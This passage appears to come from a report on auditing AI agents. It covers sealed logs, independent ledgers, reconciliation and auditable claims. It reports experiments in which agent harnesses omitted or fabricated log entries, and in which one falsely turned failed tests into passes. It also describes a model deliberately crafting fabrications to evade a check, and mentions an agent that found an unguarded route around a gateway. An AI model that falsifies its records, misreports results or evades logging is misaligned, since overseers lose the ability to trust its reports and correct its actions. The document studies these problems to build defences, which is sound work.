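Numbering the entries doesn't help, because email c never receives a number. Checking more often doesn't help either. Dai and colleagues saw a similar failure in practice when a harness's own hash chain verified despite 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

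The proofs are short because they rest mainly on the condition in Corollary 1. The condition holds whenever the auditor reads only the operator's own log. It fails if every outside email has to pass through an independent gateway and the auditor reads the gateway's log, because email c would then appear there. The corollaries don't establish that a gateway log would be enough to prove completeness. The assumption that the audited party never invents an action favors operators, which makes the result stronger, because even an operator that never fabricates an entry can't prove completeness just by sealing its log.

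### What sealing still prevents

Sealing can still make opportunistic selective reporting much harder, because it limits when an operator can choose what to leave out. Suppose the agent's first email is blocked at 10:00 on Monday, an auditor receives a checkpoint at 10:05, and the complaint arrives on Tuesday. By then the operator can't remove the blocked attempt without detection. It would have had to leave the attempt out within those five minutes, before it knew that anyone would complain.

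If a checkpoint shows that a company had 1,000 entries on Monday, the company can't later plausibly claim to have no records. It can therefore no longer pass for one of the firms without records in the disclosure model. If it hands over 900 entries, the auditor knows that 100 are missing but can't recover their content from the fingerprint.

Much of this protection disappears if the operator can guess the outcome of a run. If an administrator turns recording off before a risky run, every later checkpoint will still verify. The operator can also delay a checkpoint until it knows how a run ended, so the auditor has to fix the schedule in advance and ask about each late checkpoint.

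## Can continuous logging outside the agent rule out omissions?

A checkpoint can't reveal an email that never entered the log, but a record kept by someone else might. If software outside the agent's harness automatically recorded every action, and nobody could choose what it captured, the operator would seem to have no chance to leave anything out. Accountants have worked on this idea since the 1980s, and Dai and colleagues tested a version of it on AI agents in 2026.

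### Continuous auditing

Traditional auditors test a sample of transactions after the period ends, which gives the company months to tidy its records. *Continuous Auditing* (2018), a collection of papers, traces continuous auditing to Groomer and Murthy, who in 1989 described how a database could capture the information auditors need while transactions take place. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018), a reprint of a 1991 article, describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for internal auditors. It drew key figures from large paperless systems and displayed them on the auditors' workstations.

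Continuous auditing removes the delay between a transaction and its audit, but it can't find a sale that never entered the system. To test for missing sales, auditors start from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation of what it owes, and look for the matching entry in the books. Zhao and colleagues point out that by default there is no such outside source to check an agent's log against, because nothing else records each action, so someone has to build one.

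### What would remove the operator's discretion

Continuous logging can remove most of an operator's choices about what to record, but only if it meets several conditions. Each condition prevents one way of recording selectively but leaves another possible.

| Condition | Choice it removes | Choice it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recording is always on | Switching it off before a risky run | Giving the task to an agent that the log doesn't cover |
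| The operator fixes the capture policy before the run | Dropping actions or fields once the outcome is known | Writing a convenient policy from the start |
| Capture happens at a point every action must pass | Sending an action by an unlogged route | Opening a new route that nobody has told the auditor about |
| A second writer records the same actions | Leaving an action out of the only record | Leaving it out of both, if one party controls both |
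| Another party holds a copy | Deleting or editing entries after a complaint | Leaving entries out before the copy is made |
| Staff reconcile the records routinely | Not looking until somebody asks | Explaining discrepancies away |
| Entries have numbers, and the log has start and stop markers | Passing off a gap as a quiet period | Taking actions that never receive a number |

A company that logs an agent continuously has to decide whether the agent keeps working when logging fails. If it does, anyone who wants an unlogged run can wait for an outage or cause one. If it doesn't, an outage also stops the work that depends on the agent. A company could reasonably accept that for payments. For internal searches, it might let the agent continue and mark the gap in the log.

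A capture policy is of little use if the operator can replace it without anyone noticing. The operator can send the policy's fingerprint to its auditor at the start of each quarter and apply any change only to later runs. If the policy stopped covering blocked emails in March, the auditor can then ask what the company knew at the time.

The hardest condition to meet is that every action must pass through a point where it can be logged. At the fictional firm with the document agent, every external email goes through the mail gateway, so the firm's records showed an email that was missing from the agent's log. A real company would have to close the other routes, for instance by blocking the agent's access to outside webmail services. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway should also record which program sent each message and check for a matching grant of permission before delivery. This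 check would stop an unapproved email as well as record it.

They also want official guidance to call for each deployment to have a named second writer for every class of consequential action. For a payment, the obvious choice is the bank, because it is a separate company that issues its own statement. A mail gateway's log is weaker evidence if the operator runs the gateway.

Reconciliation has to match individual entries. Consider a hypothetical day of emails:

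| Email | In the harness's log | In the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, to a lawyer | Yes | Yes |
| 11:15, to a client | Yes | Yes |
| 13:40, to a newspaper | No | Yes |
| 16:05, to the auditor | Yes | No |

Each log contains three emails, so comparing the totals reveals nothing wrong. Checking each email in the gateway's log against the harness's log reveals that the harness didn't record the email to the newspaper. Checking in the other direction reveals an email to the auditor that appears only in the harness's log. It may have failed to send, or somebody may have invented it. If staff make this comparison every day, they can investigate while other records still exist, whereas a provider may already have deleted its copy by the time someone complains.

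Numbering log entries works best if the gateway assigns each number before it forwards the request, because a deleted entry then leaves a gap in the sequence. A regular "still running" entry distinguishes a period without requests from an outage. Entries that record when logging starts and stops should also name whoever switched it off, information that was missing in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

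### What agent frameworks record today

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for programming, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found no record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen frameworks keep nothing similar, and the other three keep an append-only log written by that same software. One of the three adds a checksum, but the same software computes it.

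A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the remaining framework partial credit, but a blind human check of that disagreement supported the first model's verdict. Two people also checked a sample of the first model's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33, just below the researchers' 80 per cent threshold. Still, if the finding were wrong, a framework's developers could easily refute it by pointing to the mechanism. The finding concerns what the frameworks supply, so a company that has put its own gateway in front of an agent may be better off. It also leaves out Claude Code, because its source code was not publicly available in a form the researchers could use.

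To test whether sealing the log would help, the researchers had aider, a coding agent, keep a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log. In fourteen runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another fourteen, it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, stating that every test passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed it from whatever it had written.

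The researchers also found a gap in the record that they hadn't planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, or one with an argument it doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for another, without saving the reply or the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, this left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs. Of the 412 calls that the model requested, 37 (9 per cent) were missing, and the researchers could explain all but two by these rejections.

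The refused calls never ran, so the record isn't missing their effects. But an auditor may still need to know about them, just as they need to know about the blocked first attempt to send the misdirected email. None of the records showed any sign that something was missing. Such gaps were uncommon overall. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 contained an error or omission that would mislead a reader, and 31 of these came from SWE-agent.

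### What careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reader could make up for the lack of a second record. They had the five harnesses attempt fourteen programming tasks twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Eight tasks reproduced failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. Three models from different companies then read the 140 records one at a time.

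When given the record, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the fault that the agent had been trying to fix in 91 per cent of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 81 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 per cent. With only the final code, none did better than 17 per cent. Five human volunteers each read one record per task, and the majority named the fault in 11 of 14 tasks.

The models were much worse at judging their evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answer and label those that rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude gave that label to 87 per cent of its quotations, but a mechanical check confirmed only 69 per cent. Gemini labelled 96 per cent, and the check confirmed 41 per cent. The check was lenient because it accepted tool output that the harness had recorded. Only 16 to 22 per cent of the models' quotations came from material the harness had not written.

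Next, the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records. They removed a message, edited one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added a fabricated one. Readers saw either the original or the changed copy, without knowing which.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
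| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but it also flagged many clean ones. If somebody altered ten of a company's 1,000 records, Gemini would, at these rates, flag about eight or nine of the ten along with roughly 410 clean records. Claude would find about five and flag some 50 clean ones. Claude is better in practice because it flags far fewer clean records, although it misses half of the altered ones.

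The researchers revised their method of altering records five times, until a model that saw both copies side by side could pick the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time, down from 84 per cent at the start. A second model still managed 61 per cent, slightly better than chance. Less careful forgeries would presumably be easier to spot.

Omissions were particularly hard to notice. Claude and DeepSeek also read the records that aider had falsified while it ran, and this time they were asked directly whether each was faithful. Claude objected to 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to 8 of the 14 that lacked a reply and to 11 of 14 honest ones. Both caught the invented paragraph more often, Claude every time and DeepSeek 11 times out of 14. A suspicious reader could check that paragraph because it described a test run for which the record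 contained no output, but a missing reply leaves no such clue.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, whatever it writes in its own log. Dai and colleagues therefore make a second record at both points. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, sits between the harness and the model and records every request and reply. Other software records each process that starts and each file that changes. The researchers keep all these entries in a ledger outside the harness.

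The ledger is a tamper-evident log with numbered entries and a hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest fingerprint. Another small program copies the harness's record while the harness writes it, so comparing the file with that copy would reveal a later edit.

Software then compares the record with the ledger piece by piece. A piece is one text from the model, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. A piece found only in the ledger is an omission, and one found only in the record is a fabrication or an altered entry. In the falsified aider runs, the ledger contained the missing reply in all 14 cases of omission and lacked the invented paragraph in all 14 cases of fabrication, so the comparison found all 28 falsehoods that the hash chain had missed.

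The comparison has to be mechanical to be of much use. When the researchers gave the model readers the ledger along with the record, the readers got no better at naming the fault. In the 140 runs with Claude as the agent's model, their success rates changed by about two percentage points at most, and in the later runs with GPT-5.5, Claude's success rate as a reader fell by six points. The researchers did not ask the readers to use the ledger to look for alterations, so readers might do better at that task.

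Each harness has its own record format, so each needs a short rule for splitting the record into pieces. Some also need exemptions, because a harness may legitimately record things that never reach the model. The most common example is the output of the last tool call. If the run ends there, the harness never sends that output to the model, so the proxy has nothing to compare it with.

These exemptions are the weak point in the result of the first large test, because the number of false alarms depends on which exemptions one accepts. The test used 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek's model, whose records the researchers had not used when they wrote their rules. The comparison found 109 of the 115 alterations: 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 changed entries and 43 of 44 omissions. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the check for fabrications also flagged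 37 of the 115 clean records. After they added more exemptions, it flagged one.

The lower figure is too favourable, because the researchers had already seen the records when they wrote some of the exemptions. The higher figure may make the check look somewhat worse than it is, because most of the 37 alarms came from unsent final outputs, which the researchers had already exempted for one format and then had to exempt for two others. An operator that installs such a check on a new harness should expect a number of alarms closer to 37 at first.

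The researchers fixed every rule and exemption in advance, then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5. They later added the other two harnesses under the same rules.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the check for fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, some exemptions added later | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
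| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

A check that never objects to anything would also flag no clean records. The researchers ruled this out by comparing 199 clean records with ledgers from runs of different tasks, and the check flagged every one. Zero false alarms in 140 records still doesn't mean that there will never be any. If r is the true rate and the runs are independent, r could be as high as the value at which 140 clean results in a row would happen only one time in twenty:

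(1 − r)¹⁴⁰ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 0.021.

For a company with 10,000 agent runs a month, that would be up to about 210 false alarms.

The zeros also apply only to the check for fabrications. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, all because of calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. It flagged six more in the last test, where a harness had shortened long files. Nobody had tampered with those records, but a company's staff would have to investigate to learn that. The figure of 52 out of 56 also depends on a correction. The script that the researchers had chosen in advance couldn't read one harness's records properly and found only three of the eight omissions there. It found all eight after they fixed how it read the data.

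The researchers also tested the check against a model that knew the rules and tried to add an undetectable fabrication to each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50. The original check caught 65 attempts and missed 35. After a small repair between rounds, the check caught all 50 attempts in the second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. A company should therefore expect to keep repairing such a check as long as somebody has a reason to evade it.

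### A harness that misleads the model too

The ledger of model traffic can't expose a harness that gives the model false information and writes the same falsehood in its log, because the two records agree. Dai and colleagues constructed this case with a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the log.

The process records exposed the lie. When a test program ends, it returns a code that signals success or failure, and the second writer had recorded that code independently. The comparison detected the false report in all 11 runs with a failed test to misreport, and produced no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

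In two runs the fault remained unfixed. Claude correctly reported this when it had only the harness's record, but when it also had the ledger, it concluded both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how an official-looking second record can make a false statement more credible.

A false statement by the model itself raises the same difficulty. If a model writes "all tests pass" when they don't, the sentence appears in both the record and the traffic log, so reconciliation finds no mismatch. The ledger proves only that the model produced the words. To check whether they were true, an auditor needs a record of what happened, such as the test program's exit code or the mail server's delivery entry.

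### The model provider as a witness

In the examples so far, the second writer has belonged to the same operator as the agent. Dai and colleagues assume that this operator is honest. That assumption matters because the harness could not change existing entries in their database, but the database's owner could remove that protection and rewrite the ledger.

The model provider stores its own copies of model calls, which the operator can't change. For the 84 runs with fixed rules, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls within 24 hours. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and repeating the comparison with the provider's copies gave the same findings. This check would expose an operator's edits to model calls in the ledger.

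Checking the provider's copies is less useful against an operator that hides an entire run. The researchers requested each copy by the call's identifier, so they had to know that the call existed. If an operator deleted a run from both its log and its ledger, the auditor would have no identifier to look up. To detect the deletion, the auditor would need a list, or at least a count, from the provider of all calls made from the company's accounts during the period. Even that would miss any calls the operator made through another account or provider.

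The provider also returned copies of only 72 and 74 per cent of calls for the two harnesses that the researchers added later, which receive the model's replies piece by piece. All the returned copies matched. The researchers tested only one provider, and others may store less data or delete it sooner.

A provider's records are also less independent when the provider makes the agent. Anthropic supplies both the model and the harness for its office agent, Cowork. Anthropic's copy of the records can help an auditor who distrusts the company using Cowork, but it helps much less in checking whether Cowork's own logging left something out.

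### From the test sandbox to a company

The experiments cover five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, with runs of at most seven minutes. Longer runs would probably produce more false alarms. A harness has to shorten or summarise a conversation that grows too long, and this kind of bookkeeping caused several of the discrepancies in clean records. A harness would do much more of it for an agent that works for days.

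The researchers were the only operator, and they wanted the ledger to work. Nobody has tested the method at a company whose managers would rather an auditor not find something. An operator that controls both records can alter both or temporarily switch both off, and the records will still match when they are reconciled. The second writer must therefore answer to someone other than that operator, or at least send its checkpoints to an outsider at fixed times.

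In the runs with fixed rules, the researchers also confined each harness so that the proxy was its only connection to the outside. No run connected by any other route. A company can't copy this arrangement directly, because an office agent has to reach mail servers, customer databases and payment services. Each connection needs its own point through which every action must pass. A log of processes and files on the agent's computer won't show what a remote payment service did with a request.

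Some actions may bypass every such point. An agent that finds an unguarded route to the internet, as one did at OpenAI in May 2026, leaves no entry in a gateway's log. The log can't show whether an agent can get around the gateway, so an auditor has to test the company's network separately.

Within these limits, an outside ledger makes selective capture much harder. A harness cannot drop a message without leaving a discrepancy, and a manager who wants an unlogged run has to involve whoever controls the second writer. This is a large improvement on the sixteen frameworks, where the software that ran the agent was the only writer.

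But someone still has to decide which agents the ledger covers. If an employee gives a sensitive task to an agent through a personal account on a home computer, neither record will have an entry for it, so the two will match. A company has to find such agents through other sources, such as expense claims or access logs for the files they used.

The operator still decides which records to show. It can reconcile its records every night and then give a customer only the records from weeks in which nothing went wrong. More reliable record-keeping makes an operator's silence look worse to outsiders, but only if they know the records exist and ask for them. Better records would not have made OpenAI tell the Australian agency any sooner about the breach, because OpenAI had already documented it.

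## How does an auditor get from records to a verdict?

An operator usually provides records to support a statement about its agent, such as "every action is logged" or "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check either statement as worded, even with access to every record.

The second statement comes from the fictional firm whose document agent emails attachments to outsiders. An auditor testing it has to guess which emails it covers, over what period, and whether a click in the agent's own chat window counts as approval. Generous and strict guesses could lead to opposite results from the same records.

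The claim "every action is logged" is even harder to check, because the obvious place to look is the log, and the log doesn't show which actions are missing from it. "Action" is also vague. The asset manager in Voroshilov's simulation could have made this claim in good faith while keeping no record of the agent's searches, if it counted only sent emails as actions. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a claim that an auditor can test: each external action, with the arguments that set its effect, matches an entry in an independent record that all such actions must reach, and each entry in that record matches the agent's log. Even then, the auditor can't rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

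### Fixing the test in advance

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and a decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition because it specifies none of the required details.

The firm's policy, P-7, requires every outside email with an attachment to be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and a grant the agent obtained on its own behalf doesn't count. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The table sets out the firm's claim about March and some hypothetical choices the firm could make if it settled the terms after seeing the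 results.

| Element | The March claim | A convenient choice after the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3 | A policy under which a click in the chat window is enough |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 | A period that ends on 5 March, the day before an awkward email |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, the authorization server's grant log and the mail gateway's delivery log | The agent's log alone, which lacks one email |
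| Decision rule | Three possible verdicts, with the gateway's log as evidence of coverage | Every email counts as approved unless someone proves otherwise |

Each choice in the last column would improve the firm's result without changing a single record.

Evaluation scores show how much such a choice can matter. Zhao and colleagues tested a tool from their benchmark, CatchBench. The tool flags agents whose configuration gives them more access than their task needs. It scored 0.65 on 1,187 configurations from six sources, on a scale where 1 is perfect and misses and false alarms both lower the score. Its scores on individual sources ranged from 0.41 to 0.96. A vendor that could pick the source after seeing the scores would advertise 0.96. That score means little, because a rule that looks only at the order of the declarations scores 1.00 on the same source.

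Zhao and colleagues say auditors should agree on the decision rule with the operator before they examine any records. This restrains the auditor more than the operator, which already has its own logs. A firm that drafts its March claim in April can read the logs first and word the claim to avoid any awkward emails. It would be safer for the firm to lodge the claim with the auditor before March begins, as it can with its capture policy.

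A claim fixed in advance can still be too narrow. The March claim leaves out emails without attachments, so even if it passed, the firm couldn't fairly keep advertising that a person approves *every* external email. Zhao and colleagues propose that operators write public claims in auditable form from the start and keep the completed worksheet with each claim.

The approach comes from assurance work, in which a practitioner checks a statement for the people who will rely on it. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, an international standard for assurance engagements other than audits or reviews of past financial information, sets conditions for accepting such work. The practitioner must find that the criteria for judging the statement are suitable, including that they are neutral and complete, and must expect to be able to get the necessary evidence. The practitioner and the client must also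 agree on the terms in writing.

If the client later wants different terms, the auditor may accept them only with a reasonable justification and must not disregard evidence obtained before the change. For example, an auditor who had already seen the awkward email of 6 March would still have to consider it, even if the firm now wanted the period to end on 5 March.

### Three verdicts

When a claim is that every action in scope meets a policy, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts:

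- **Contradicted:** the required records establish that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

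Suppose the gateway's log shows that the agent sent 200 emails with attachments in March, and the auditor finds that one had no grant. That one email makes the claim false, so the auditor could stop there. To support the claim, the auditor would need 200 valid grants and evidence that the agent sent no other emails with attachments that month.

Zhao and colleagues prove the first half of this in the same model that they use for hash chains and signatures.

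**Proposition 1.** Suppose a policy requires a grant for each action in scope. If the records show such an action, and a grant log with no gaps for the relevant period lists no grant covering it, then "contradicted" is the right verdict in every world that could have produced those records.

*Proof.* In this model nobody records an action that never happened, so the action took place in each of these worlds. The grant log has no gaps and the audited party can't alter it, so any grant for the action would appear there. The log lists none, so the action broke the policy and the claim is false.

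Support is a harder verdict to reach because, by Corollary 1, a sound rule can never return it if one more forbidden action could have occurred without changing the independent records.

Despite this asymmetry, a contradiction under P-7 still requires one complete record. A single authentic delivery entry would be enough to show a breach of a rule against sending emails at night. But P-7 requires a grant, so the auditor has to establish that there was none. If grants stay valid for 30 days, a grant for an email sent on 6 March could date from as early as 4 February, and the grant log must be complete from then on. If the operator loses even one hour of that log, the auditor may be unable to establish a contradiction.

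The verdicts also don't reflect the number of violations. One violation in 10,000 emails contradicts the claim just as 5,000 would. In a professional engagement, an auditor would consider materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to matter to people relying on the result. Zhao and colleagues leave this out, along with sampling and the auditor's independence, and say their verdicts aren't assurance opinions. An auditor should therefore report the number of violations beside the verdict.

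### The email case in five states

Zhao and colleagues apply the March claim to five states of evidence. They created the records for teaching, without running an agent, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

| State | Records the auditor has | Finding | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: before any run | List of permitted tools with no limit on recipients; settings for an approval step | The agent may email any address | Undecidable, because a configuration contains no emails |
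| B: email to the lawyer | All three logs, which agree on recipient and fingerprint; approval came before sending | Met P-7 | Not enough for support until every other email also matches |
| C: email to the press | A click in the chat interface; the gateway's delivery entry; no grant in a complete grant log | Violated P-7 | Contradicted |
| D: email from the lost hour | No grant named and no shared identifier; the firm lost the grant log for that hour | Undecidable | Would block support even without the press email |
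| E: fourth email | The agent's signed log verifies but lacks the email; the gateway shows it; no matching grant | Undecidable | Would also block support by itself |

A vendor that answers a buyer's questions with a screenshot of its approval settings is offering state A evidence. The settings are worth checking, but they can't show whether anyone approved the emails the agent sent in March.

The firm may have had a valid grant for the email in state D but lost the only record of it when it moved its storage. Zhao and colleagues point out that a missing record doesn't show that the grant never existed, so an auditor would be wrong to report a violation. They would report the lost log separately from the verdict, as a failure of record-keeping.

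The fourth email may be a second violation, because the gateway delivered it and the authorization server has no matching grant. But P-7 covers only emails the agent sent, and the gateway identifies only the account, which people may also use. To decide, the auditor needs to know which program sent the message.

The method still needs a real test. Zhao and colleagues outline one but have not carried it out. Testers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then remove fields or whole logs and re-sign a shortened log. They would count how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they wrongly reported a contradiction, and how long each check took.

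### A confirmation that is not a grant

The email to the press is the one that decides the case. The click under Alvarez's account doesn't satisfy P-7, which requires a grant.

If the policy had said only that "a person must approve each email", an auditor could not have decided the question from the same records. The click might have been a genuine approval, and no log would list every approval given in a chat window, by phone or in person. P-7 makes the question answerable by specifying where an approval must appear. The drawback is that an email Alvarez wanted to send, and knowingly approved, can still break the policy if the approval doesn't appear there.

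Zhao and colleagues prove a related limit on support:

**Corollary 2.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that set its effect. If the independent records do not show such an approval for some action, because only the audited party recorded it or because a value is missing, then no sound rule returns "supported".

*Proof.* If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If it is true, consider a second world in which nobody gave that approval. The independent records and the audited party's own records can be the same in both worlds. Lemma 1 covers this case, so the rule must return "undecidable".

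Missing values matter in practice. If the authorization server recorded that Alvarez approved an email to the lawyer but not which file the agent could attach, the agent could have attached any document in the folder and the record would look the same. Companies already apply a similar principle to payments, where one person approves, another pays, and the approval goes into a separate record.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an auditor can check one approval for a defined batch of actions just as well as a separate approval for each action. They add that having a person approve every action one at a time may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever software proposes. Neither kind of approval shows whether the person read the file.

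### Occurrence and completeness

To check the March emails, the auditor has to compare the logs in both directions, much as financial auditors do. ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)*, the Singapore edition of the international standard ISA 315, lists occurrence and completeness among the kinds of claims implicit in a set of accounts.

To test occurrence, the auditor starts with an entry in the agent's log and looks for the delivery at the gateway. The email to the lawyer passes this test. To test completeness, the auditor starts at the gateway and looks for each delivery in the agent's log. This reveals the fourth email. An auditor who worked only from the agent's log would confirm all three emails listed there and have no reason to look for another.

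Two more of the standard's categories are easy to apply to records of agents' actions. Accuracy would cover a wrong recipient or fingerprint in an entry. Cutoff, which means recording a transaction in the correct period, would matter for an email sent just before midnight on 31 March and delivered on 1 April.

Auditors also have experience with events that leave only electronic traces. In the ISCA text's example, an auditor can't observe a telecommunications company's calls, so the auditor typically tests the controls that capture each call and transfer it to the billing system. An auditor can test the agent's gateway in a similar way, for instance by trying to send an email from the agent's machine by another route. A gateway log with 200 entries is good evidence of coverage only if such attempts fail.

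### What an auditor can rebuild afterwards

If a log is missing, some of its information may survive elsewhere. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an auditor can recover when several agents have written a text together and only the text remains. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues use the results as evidence that some accountability can remain without logs.

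This method uses secret keys to hide a signal in each agent's choice of words. The auditor holds a register of the keys and moves a window along the text, scoring how well each key fits the words inside it. A change in the best-fitting key suggests that another agent has taken over. The first test used conversations among four, five or six agents, arranged in a star, a chain or a tree, for a total of nine settings. The table shows the range of results across these settings.

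| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent | Match with the true order of agents (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Secret keys, new method | 82–87% | 0.91–0.95 |
| Secret keys, two older methods adapted to the task | 74–84% | 0.33–0.62 |
| Statistical comparison with a prototype of each agent, no keys | 73–77% | 0.78–0.83 |
| Language models asked to divide up the text | 19–32% | – |

The keys improved accuracy by only 5 to 12 percentage points over the statistical comparison, so an auditor with good prototypes could attribute much of the text without the keys. The keys gave a clearer improvement in recovering the order of the agents.

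The second test was closer to an audit. It used transcripts of failed runs from the Who&When benchmark, in which annotators had marked the agent responsible for each failure. The researchers removed every agent's name, restored the names using the keys, and then ran three automated procedures to find the responsible agent.

| Procedure | Right agent, full transcript | Names removed, no keys | Names removed, keys used |
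|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole transcript at once | 54% | 4% | 24% |
| Read it step by step | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| Narrow it down by halves | 44% | 0% | 22% |

With the keys, the procedures recovered roughly half of what they could find in a full transcript, up from almost nothing without them. An auditor who relied on the procedures would still fail to name the right agent more than three times in four. The procedures were worse at finding the step at which the run went wrong. After the researchers removed the names, the procedures found that step in 3 to 10 per cent of cases without keys and 4 to 15 per cent with them.

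In another variant, the researchers scrambled the boundaries between messages. One procedure with keys then named the right agent slightly more often than it had on the intact transcript (37 per cent against 33 per cent), which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise.

Heavy rewriting of the text erodes the signal. The researchers did not test agents that try to forge or suppress it. Some actions leave too little text to analyse, such as a payment with just an amount and an account number.

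Even perfect attribution wouldn't show whether the email from the lost hour was authorized, because an email's text doesn't reveal whether a permission grant existed. According to *Auditable Agents*, this kind of recovery can't be used to check policies or repair altered records. The paper's supporting experiments all use the research group's own tools, and the group hasn't carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

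### Who should bear the uncertainty?

Some questions will therefore remain undecidable. If a missing grant log has no consequences, the firm benefits from the gap whenever the log would have counted against it. But if the gap counts as a violation, the firm may be held responsible for something that never happened. Zhao and colleagues treat the email from the lost hour as undecidable, but leave open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

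Financial auditors have a stricter rule for individual items they select for testing. Under XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), New Zealand's edition of the international standard on audit sampling, an auditor who can't carry out the planned test on an item, for example because its documentation has been lost, must first look for a suitable alternative. If there is none, the auditor must treat the item as a deviation from the control, or as a misstatement if the test concerned an amount. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025) has the same rule for Britain.

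An auditor who selected the email from the lost hour when testing the firm's approval control would therefore count it as a failure of the control. The auditor must also investigate the cause. The failure is a reason to rely less on the control, but it does not establish that a particular person sent an unauthorised email.

The best argument for holding missing records against the operator is that the operator chose the storage, the retention period and the backups, and outsiders had no say. The operator would also gain the most if a missing log always led to a milder verdict than an incriminating one.

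There are also good reasons not to hold a gap in the log against someone. Some gaps are outside the operator's control, such as the missing file names in Microsoft's Copilot log, which few customers could have known about. The person harmed may also be an employee like Alvarez, who didn't run the server. And an operator that faces the same penalty for a gap as for a violation has a reason to fill the gap with an invented entry, which is worse for everyone than leaving the gap.

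In the disclosure model, firms with bad records stay silent and pass for firms with none. Suppose outsiders took the strict approach and gave every silent firm the worst possible score, zero. Every firm with a better record would then disclose it, but firms with no record would also get zero, although their average conduct is 50. If half of all firms had records, the strict approach would expose 21 hidden records per 100 firms and unfairly penalise 50 firms. If 90 per cent had records, it would expose 22 and unfairly penalise 10, and at 99 per cent it would expose 9 and unfairly penalise 1. This suggests that the case for holding silence against a firm gets stronger as reliable logging becomes normal, and is fairly weak while many agent products still run without a complete record.

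For an individual claim, an auditor can often report a range instead of choosing how to count undecidable cases. Suppose that, of the 200 March emails, 197 had valid grants, one had none and two were undecidable. The share of violations is then between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. If 40 emails were undecidable, the range would run from 0.5 to 20.5 per cent, and a buyer could see how much the firm's records left unsettled without the auditor accusing anyone. The range is valid only if the gateway's count of 200 is complete.

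When the gaps in the records are too large, auditors can decline to give a clean (unmodified) opinion. The ISCA text describes a company whose poorly managed computer systems cast serious doubt on its accounting records. The auditor may conclude that there is probably not enough evidence for a clean opinion, and may then have to qualify the opinion, disclaim it or withdraw. A disclaimer leaves open whether the accounts are wrong, but the company still has to explain to its lenders why it has no clean opinion.

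An agent's operator could face the same consequence if the decision rule covered missing records from the start. The firm and its auditor might agree in February that a grant log lost by the firm counts as a failed control, that a gap caused by an outside provider doesn't, and that neither of them will call the March claim supported if more than two emails are undecidable. The firm would then know the consequence of losing an hour of records before it had any reason to lose them.

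## Must everything be recorded, or is a sample enough?

An operator that has to answer for missing records can keep them all at little computing cost. Reading them takes far more time and money, and a complete log exposes information about the customers and employees who appear in it.

### What full recording costs

The Aegis gateway adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, according to Nian and colleagues. This is the total time for extracting the call's arguments, sending them to the gateway, scanning them and applying the policy. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds for one call in twenty and 23.1 milliseconds for one in a hundred, which a user would still hardly notice.

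Other prototypes add even less. The system in *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds about 2.7 milliseconds per run. This lengthened a minimal task by 65.9 per cent, but only because the task itself took about four milliseconds. On a batch with 50 parallel branches, the increase was 4.4 per cent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports an average of 0.17 milliseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call, but its developers timed this on a single laptop and did not test heavy loads.

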